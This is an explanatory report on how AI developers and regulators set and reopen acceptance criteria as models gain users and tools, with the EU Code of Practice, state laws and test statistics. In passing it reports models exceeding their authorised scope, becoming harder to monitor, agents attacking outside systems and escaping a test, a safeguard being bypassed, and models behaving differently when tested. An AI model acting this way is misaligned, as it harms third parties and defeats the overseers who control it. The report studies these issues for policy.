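OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of how it holds back releases when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It did not hold back the whole series, since it published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

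OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of how the newer model behaved. A capability threshold does not explain the different decisions, because GPT-6 Astra was already at the highest level. How often a model exceeds its authority is much closer to a failure rate than to a measure of ability, and to predict the next such decision, an outsider would need to know how often a model can do so before OpenAI withholds it.

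OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it becomes available outside the company. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model has access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour. Wider access therefore prompts a new review, but growth in the number of users after public release does not move a model to a new stage.

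In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It hopes these documents will become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

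Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, followed the usual pattern more closely. Anthropic judged that the model had passed one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. Such a result determines which safeguards the model needs, regardless of how many people use it.

The gap between two thresholds can be wide. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers models that help novices create known threats, and its Critical threshold includes models that help experts develop dangerous new ones. OpenAI describes the risk at High as more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups. That frequency depends partly on how many people have access to the model, so the expected number of attacks could rise a great deal as access expands, even if the model stays between the two thresholds.

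### When competitors are less careful

Some developers reserve the right to relax their standards if competitors have weaker ones. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a news article about version 2 of OpenAI's framework, reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

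The condition about overall risk matters most. If a competitor's model refuses half of all dangerous requests, a company could lower its refusal rate from 90% to 51% and still have the stronger safeguards. Whether that would increase overall risk depends on how easily attackers could already use the competitor's model, which, as Williams and colleagues argued, is difficult to judge from outside.

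In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

There is a serious argument for such a change. If one company pauses and the others continue, the dangerous capability will still be developed, possibly by a less careful company. The company that paused may also lose revenue and influence it could have used to improve safety elsewhere. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its own pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, and that developers need shared standards so that caution does not put them at a disadvantage.

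The objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing and may do so without a promise. If the promise lapses whenever the lead is small, it does not apply when commercial pressure is greatest. The company also has to judge the size of its own lead, and has a financial reason to find it small. OpenAI's pause suggests that a company can stop some work under competition, at least briefly, but it does not show that any company would stop for a year.

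OpenAI proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry, with developers required to show evidence of adequate safeguards to pass each one. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity would give developers a common scale, but, like training compute, it does not change when a model gains users or tools. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That test could be hard for OpenAI itself to meet, because it found Astra harder to monitor than Sol.

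### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

At SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They supported each score with quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, as well as governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

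Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
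| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is three times the median, so most companies could improve greatly by copying commitments that a competitor has already made. The potential gain is largest in governance, where companies can also borrow from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Copying would help least with risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Even a company that copied its peers' best commitments would score only 39% in this area.

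Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A score of 18% therefore does not measure how safe a company's models are, or how well it manages risk compared with an airline. The assessors scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use subjective judgement. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal, so a company that managed risk well by another method could score badly. The proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the assessors. The scores date from 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

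The finding about discretion depends less on the choice of benchmark, because anyone can check it against the texts. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and often did not make clear who could veto a decision. Meta's current framework, for example, lists the changes to a model that call for a new report but still promises those reports only "as appropriate".

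## What AI laws require when a model or its use changes

A company that writes its own safety framework can usually change it without outside approval. Most AI laws let the developer choose the acceptance criterion but require it to publish, justify or report on that choice. The laws differ in whether the number of users matters and in which changes require an earlier decision to be reconsidered.

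| Rules | Who sets the limit | How scale counts | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models | The developer, which must justify it to a regulator | The number of users is one factor among many | A material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident |
| EU, "high-risk" systems | The provider judges residual risk, within detailed legal requirements | More use does not count by itself | A "substantial modification" that the first assessment did not plan for |
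| California | The developer, which must publish it | Training compute and company revenue count, but users do not | A new or "substantially modified" model, as the developer defines it |
| US federal review | The government | Not public | Not public |

### Which models and systems the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act has two sets of rules that matter for an expansion. The first covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a legal term for risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The second covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or form part of regulated products such as medical devices.

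A model that reaches the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower compute figure to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

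The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above it. The criteria listed in Recital 111 of the Act include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

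Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If 50,000 European businesses adopt it and the developer then lets it operate a web browser, the Commission could designate it even though its training compute has not changed. Designation would bring the model under the stricter rules but would not cap its number of users.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cut-off is 10^25 operations. A company could connect that model to a million customers' bank accounts without retraining it and stay below the cut-off. The original developer would still have to consider this new use, and the company might have duties under the rules for high-risk systems.

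### The developer chooses the limit and has to justify it

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but it does not say how much risk is acceptable. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how a developer should decide. Companies can choose to follow the chapter to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, although doing so is not conclusive evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

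Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer defines measurable "tiers" for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its behaviour or to estimates of risk. The developer must then justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. The requirement to justify overall risk improves on most developers' own frameworks, which lack a way to judge it.

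The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that the tests miss, and people who find ways around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Unlike the owner of a nuclear plant, the developer chooses both the limit and the margin. A developer that sets its limit at a test score of 60% and leaves a margin of 10 points will stop at 50%, the same score as a developer with a limit of 50% and no margin.

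Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the developer must first take steps such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.2 requires this report to justify releasing the model and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful rule in the Code for an expansion, because a developer that has written specific limits, such as "fewer than 40 million users" or "no ability to run code", will find it hard to argue later that exceeding them makes no difference. The report commits the developer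 to very little if it mentions only "a significant change in risk".

### Three times the users and a new tool

A hypothetical model has 20 million users and can write computer code but cannot run it. The systemic risk in this example is that someone uses it for a major cyberattack. The model solves 45% of the tasks in a hacking test, and its developer estimates a 0.3% chance of such an attack in a year.

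Usage then triples. The developer also wants to add a tool that lets the model run code, which raises the model's test score to 55% and doubles the risk per user. We assume that the chance of an attack is proportional to the number of users.

The developer could choose either of two criteria. The first sets a limit of 60% on the test, lowered to 50% by a 10-point margin. The second adds a limit of 1% on the yearly chance of an attack, lowered to 0.5% by a margin of half.

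| Invented version | Test score | Yearly chance of a major attack | Score below 50% | Score below 50% and chance below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million users | 45% | 0.3% | Pass | Pass |
| 60 million users | 45% | 0.9% | Pass | Fail |
| 60 million users and the new tool | 55% | 1.8% | Fail | Fail |

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires the developer to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that it selects and justifies. A trigger point may depend on time, training compute, user access, tools or inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it runs). Suppose the developer chooses every doubling of users. At 40 million users, it repeats an automated version of the hacking test, and the model still scores 45% because it has not changed. A trigger point based on user numbers achieves little if the evaluation measures only ability. However, the developer must also monitor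 how people use the model, and the findings can lead to a full assessment.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The grounds include a condition listed in the report being met, a serious incident, new tools, more inference compute and a material change in how people use the model. If the report listed exceeding 40 million users as a condition, passing that number would require an update and a full assessment. If the report gave no figure, the developer would have to decide whether a tripling of users is material.

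The conclusion of that assessment depends on the criterion. The enlarged deployment passes unchanged under the first, but under the second the developer must add safeguards that remove at least 45% of the risk, to bring it from 0.9% to below 0.5%. Both criteria seem compatible with the Code's wording, which does not require the tiers to include risk estimates. The developer must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may do so in words, and a risk that it calls "moderate" can triple without a change of label.

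The AI Office could object to the first criterion, because the Code lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk and notes that some risks grow with a model's "reach". The developer might answer that very few people are capable of a major cyberattack and that most of the next 40 million users are ordinary customers. That is a fair point about cyberattacks, for which a proportional estimate may be too high, but a poor answer for large-scale manipulation, where every new user is a potential victim.

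The Code treats the new tool more strictly than the growth in users. Because adding the tool is a deliberate change to the model, the developer has to finish the full assessment and the updated report before release. For growth in use, the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of the problem. The version with the tool fails both criteria. The developer could restrict the tool to vetted customers, or add safeguards and assess the model again. Those safeguards would have to remove at least 72% of the risk to meet the limit on the chance of an attack.

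The Code also requires a new report every six months on a developer's most capable models, except those whose capabilities, tendencies and "affordances", such as access to tools, have not changed. An appendix lists the number of users under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", so it is unclear whether the number of users counts as an affordance. If it doesn't, a developer could skip the six-monthly report for a model that had only gained users, unless the growth had materially undermined the original justification.

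### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces a developer's duties if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". This is a comparison with a baseline, and it has three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
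3. No known difference, for example in tools or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

A developer that meets these conditions does not have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report. If it meets them for every systemic risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

The second condition partly guards against the drift that occurs when each release is slightly worse than the last. A 10% increase per release would be hard to call negligible. But the Code allows developers to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and it is not clear whether a model covered by this exception can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases could still add up. Comparing every model with one that went through the full process would prevent this.

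The choice of reference model is another weakness. A model released before the Code was published qualifies as a reference without a full assessment if the developer has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Its successor may then be considered "similarly safe" to a model that nobody assessed under the Code.

In one place, the Code lets developers rely on the argument that an equivalent model is already available. They need not protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This argument is easier to defend when applied to theft protection than to safeguards on a product, because a thief would gain little from stealing an inferior model.

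### "Substantial modification" of a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets legal requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that a modification legally counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

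Using a system more does not in itself change it, so the definition works like a limit per use. Recruitment software that is used ten times as much could wrongly reject ten times as many people without needing a new assessment, although the provider must monitor the system after sale and might find the problem that way.

CERRE describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer uses the unchanged software for every job it advertises. The software then affects a broader group of people, for whom it may work less well, but its purpose is still recruitment.

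If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and assessed at the start do not count as substantial. Medical-device regulators similarly accept changes planned in advance. CERRE points out that the rule gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that plans for accuracy between 90% and 98% can make more changes without a new assessment than one that plans for 94% to 96%. The broader plan is safe only if the provider has shown that the system would be acceptable at 90%.

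A system can also become less safe without changing. In another example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses those ratings to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider improves it under a plan declared in advance. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, and the second system misses patients it would previously have flagged. Neither provider has made a substantial modification. The steam dryers at Quad Cities failed in a comparable way, because the owner had changed the conditions in which they worked.

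CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the definition, since providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. It adds that the AI Office could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial one. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, so the first recommendation calls for some caution. The second would add to companies' duties and addresses the same problem as the NRC's tracking of cumulative changes.

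The definition fits general-purpose assistants badly, because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. If a company gives all its staff an assistant and the HR department starts using it to compare job candidates, it is unclear whether the company has created a high-risk system. An agent might even start comparing candidates as part of a broader task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

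The EU has given providers more time to prepare by postponing its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

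On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers that the Commission did not name. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

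In October the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their agents attacked other organisations' systems. Several of these incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects that this broad reading could lead to the first court disputes. If this reading prevails, a developer could not treat a large internal test as exempt merely because the model is unreleased.

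By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI had acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra.

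These questions come close to the companies' acceptance criteria, but none directly concerns whether a company's limit is strict enough. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They call on the EU to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. That seems necessary because the developer chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and estimates the risk, and a mistake in any of these could make an unacceptable expansion look acceptable.

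### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not specify how strict those thresholds must be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework.

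A developer must publish a report on its assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they determine whether a modification is substantial. Each company therefore chooses which kinds of change count and how large they must be. The developer of the invented cyber model could count the new code tool as a substantial modification but not the addition of 40 million users.

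SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Wider use makes such an incident more likely, and a careful developer would include that in its assessment. But the definition, like an F/N limit, leaves out deaths that occur separately. The EU's definition is broader because a model's reach can make a risk systemic, and the Code gives public mental health as an example.

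The case for letting companies choose is that they hold much of the expertise and regulators don't yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

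That information will be much more useful with exposure figures, because a count of incidents alone cannot show whether models have become less safe.

Singer and colleagues report that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the state's legislature passed in 2025 set its own acceptance criterion, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, which has no such prohibition. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach as SB 53.

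### Federal review with unpublished criteria

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for reviewing models before release. Developers would voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days. The White House has decided to keep the framework secret, according to the opinion article *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Developers therefore cannot tell which models the government will review or what results it would accept.

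De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some test methods should stay secret. She points to export controls as an example. The government publishes the performance level at which a chip needs a licence but keeps its analysis classified, and it could likewise publish the model capabilities that trigger a review. She also wants the review to consider how widely a company will deploy a model and whether later training has materially changed it. The order limits a review to 30 days, but nobody has said when that period starts or what happens when it ends.

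The government has also intervened after a release. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their launch, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide for nineteen days. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, in Anthropic's account simply by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. TechCentral (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the severity by showing that less capable rival models could do the same. This argument, which uses a post-AI baseline, did not prevent the shutdown. A newly discovered weakness had reopened the deployment decision. The government used a law meant for physical goods, and there was no criterion that Anthropic could have tested against beforehand.

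The UK has no comparable law for advanced models. *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report of 18 November 2026, lists the lack of risk thresholds as a gap. Until the UK sets thresholds, a developer expanding there relies mainly on its own limits or on those it has justified to regulators elsewhere.

### Who should set the limits

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition for selling a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, TechCentral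 reports.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Both proposals would have outsiders test models before release, but they differ mainly over who would make the final decision.

An industry body could probably recruit experts and revise its tests faster than a government agency, which matters when models change every few months. But the companies it judges would pay for it, and at first they could ignore it. TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, said "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", and noted that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

 

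A federal agency could impose those penalties, but it would be easier for politicians to misuse. After the shutdown of Anthropic's models, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient". A standards body would not remove that danger, because the government would keep its existing powers. The White House has also shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

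TechCentral describes both proposals as focused on testing a model before its release. A model that passed with a million users could reach a billion without another test, unless the rules also required one at a set level of use. Whoever runs the tests could add such a rule fairly easily, since developers already count their users.

Limiting the total risk from all developers is harder. Who sets the limits matters most here, because no single developer controls the total. An agency could cap the total and give each developer a share. An industry body could do the same, but only for the companies that joined, and if membership were voluntary, it could no longer limit the total once a company left. Neither an agency nor an industry body could easily bind developers in China.

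## What testing can show about failures at larger scale

Whoever sets the limit, the developer has to show that the enlarged system stays under it, and before an expansion much of the evidence comes from tests. Even if the unchanged-rate assumption holds, so that the system fails no more often per task after the expansion than before, the developer still has to find out what the failure rate is. The rate is easy to measure for common failures but hard for rare ones, which matter more after an expansion. A failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks would happen about once a month at the invented assistant's original scale, and ten times a month after a tenfold expansion.

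### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

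*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the rate were higher, a set of *n* tests would produce no failures less than one time in 20.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't rule out 300,000. In general, the upper bound after *n* clean tests is 3*N*/*n* failures in *N* uses, so a developer that increases use tenfold needs ten times as many clean tests to keep the same upper bound on the number of failures.

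The hypothetical assistant has a limit of $2 million of harm a month. At 100 million tasks a month and $5,000 per failure, that is 400 failures, or 4 per million tasks. Showing that the assistant is within this limit would take 750,000 tests without a failure. Its true rate is 2 per million, half the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of passing, so a rule that required a run with no failures would usually reject it.

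A longer test that allows some failures works better. With 5 million tests and no more than 12 failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still below 4 per million, and the assistant would pass about 79% of the time. However, 5 million tests is half the assistant's original monthly workload.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody experienced during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the rule gives an upper bound of 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

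The bound is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it to be cautious can have the opposite effect in later calculations, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". Suppose a developer's current model fails 50 times per million tasks, and a replacement has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 300 per million. A developer that compared 300 with 50 would keep the current model, even if all its other evidence suggested that the replacement was safer. The bound is easier to defend when a regulator is deciding whether a developer has shown that its system meets a fixed limit, because the developer should then bear the burden of proof.

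### Repeated tests are not always independent

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure. The tests would not resemble real use if the model behaved differently when it detected them. Even without that problem, a large number of tests can provide much less information than the number suggests.

Broadwater's study, in which the number of failures depended heavily on how failure was defined, tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater ran each prompt three times, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses per model.

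In the three-run test, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly identical safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Over 100 runs, Gemma failed two and a half times as often as GPT-OSS under the broadest definition of failure, which counts gibberish and failures to refuse as well as harmful answers. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences between models.

Extra runs probably don't explain most of this gap, because they make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Applying Broadwater's scoring scheme to Gemma's 9,000 responses gives a score of about 0.88, and 270 responses to the same prompts should rarely score as high as 0.978. Something else may have differed between the two rounds, such as the grading. Repetition does reliably reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, and for every model, fewer prompts had a perfect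 record after the longer test.

Repeating prompts can't show what the model would do with other prompts. The study had only 90 different prompts, so even if all 9,000 of a model's responses had been safe, the model could still fail every time on as many as 3.3% of similar prompts (3 in 90, by the rule of three). Applying the rule to all 9,000 responses gives a failure rate below 1 in 3,000, but only for repeats of the same 90 prompts.

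The tester's ability to recognise failures needs checking too. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the responses, and Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen labels by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the grader's error rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, more than twice the 1.3% rate at which GPT-OSS gave harmful answers.

### Why very low failure rates are so hard to prove

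Engineers met the same problem with aircraft software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not think this limit excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show in advance that complex software met such a requirement.

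Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the observer starts with no particular view of the rate, and the software then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first watch a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. The same formula roughly applies to tasks. After 10,000 tasks without failure, the chance that the next million will also be free of failures is about 1%.

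An observer who already has good reason to trust the software needs less testing. But a 1,000-hour test adds almost nothing if the aim is to show a typical time to failure of a million hours, because the observer must already believe the figure is roughly that high before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify so much confidence, such as a developer's record. If a developer has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%. That is well short of near certainty, and the eleventh system may differ from the others.

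Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Each fix could introduce a new fault, so the developer needs new evidence after each fix. An AI developer has a similar problem whenever it retrains a model, because the tests without failures were run on the earlier version.

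In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier message but denied having set a numerical limit for all software. What a developer can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They added that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt by then concerned whether the test equipment worked and whether testers could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

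Broadwater estimated that it cost 95 cents to generate and grade 11,250 responses from one language model. At that price, 3 billion tests would cost about $250,000, and if the model passed them all, that would indicate a failure rate below one in a billion. A large developer could easily afford this, but would have much more trouble finding 3 billion prompts that resemble real use and a grader that almost never misses a failure. Tests of agents that work for hours on each task would also cost far more.

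A developer can instead design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which designers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Designers need separate protection if the system must fail less often than that.

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to take at most one harmful action per million tasks. Proving this directly takes 3 million clean tests. If the agent attempts a harmful action at most once in 10,000 tasks, and a separate check misses at most one attempt in 100, the combined rate is also at most one in a million. Supporting those two figures would take 30,000 clean tests of the agent and 300 of the check.

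The saving depends on the agent and the check failing independently. Versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Two language models trained on similar text may well also share weaknesses. The developer should therefore test the check on harmful actions that the agent has attempted.

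### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only success or failure does not show how likely each outcome was. A model might refuse two dangerous requests in a test, but have a one in a thousand chance of answering the first and a one in a trillion chance of answering the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

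They call the chance that a query produces a particular bad output its *elicitation probability*. The forecast works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of queries like those expected in deployment, for example 1,000.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*. One way is to generate many responses and count the bad ones. Another is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to a specific bad output, which works even for extremely small probabilities.
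3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Riskier queries have higher scores.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score represents roughly the riskiest 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest roughly the riskiest 1 in 100.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share of queries scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.
6. Extend the line. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back into a probability.

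The straight line in step 5 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight. A straight line implies that −log *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

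In this invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−12, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have probabilities of at least 10^−9. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 12 to 9, and the forecast assumes that it will fall by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Riskiest share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
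|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 115,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,300 | Forecast |

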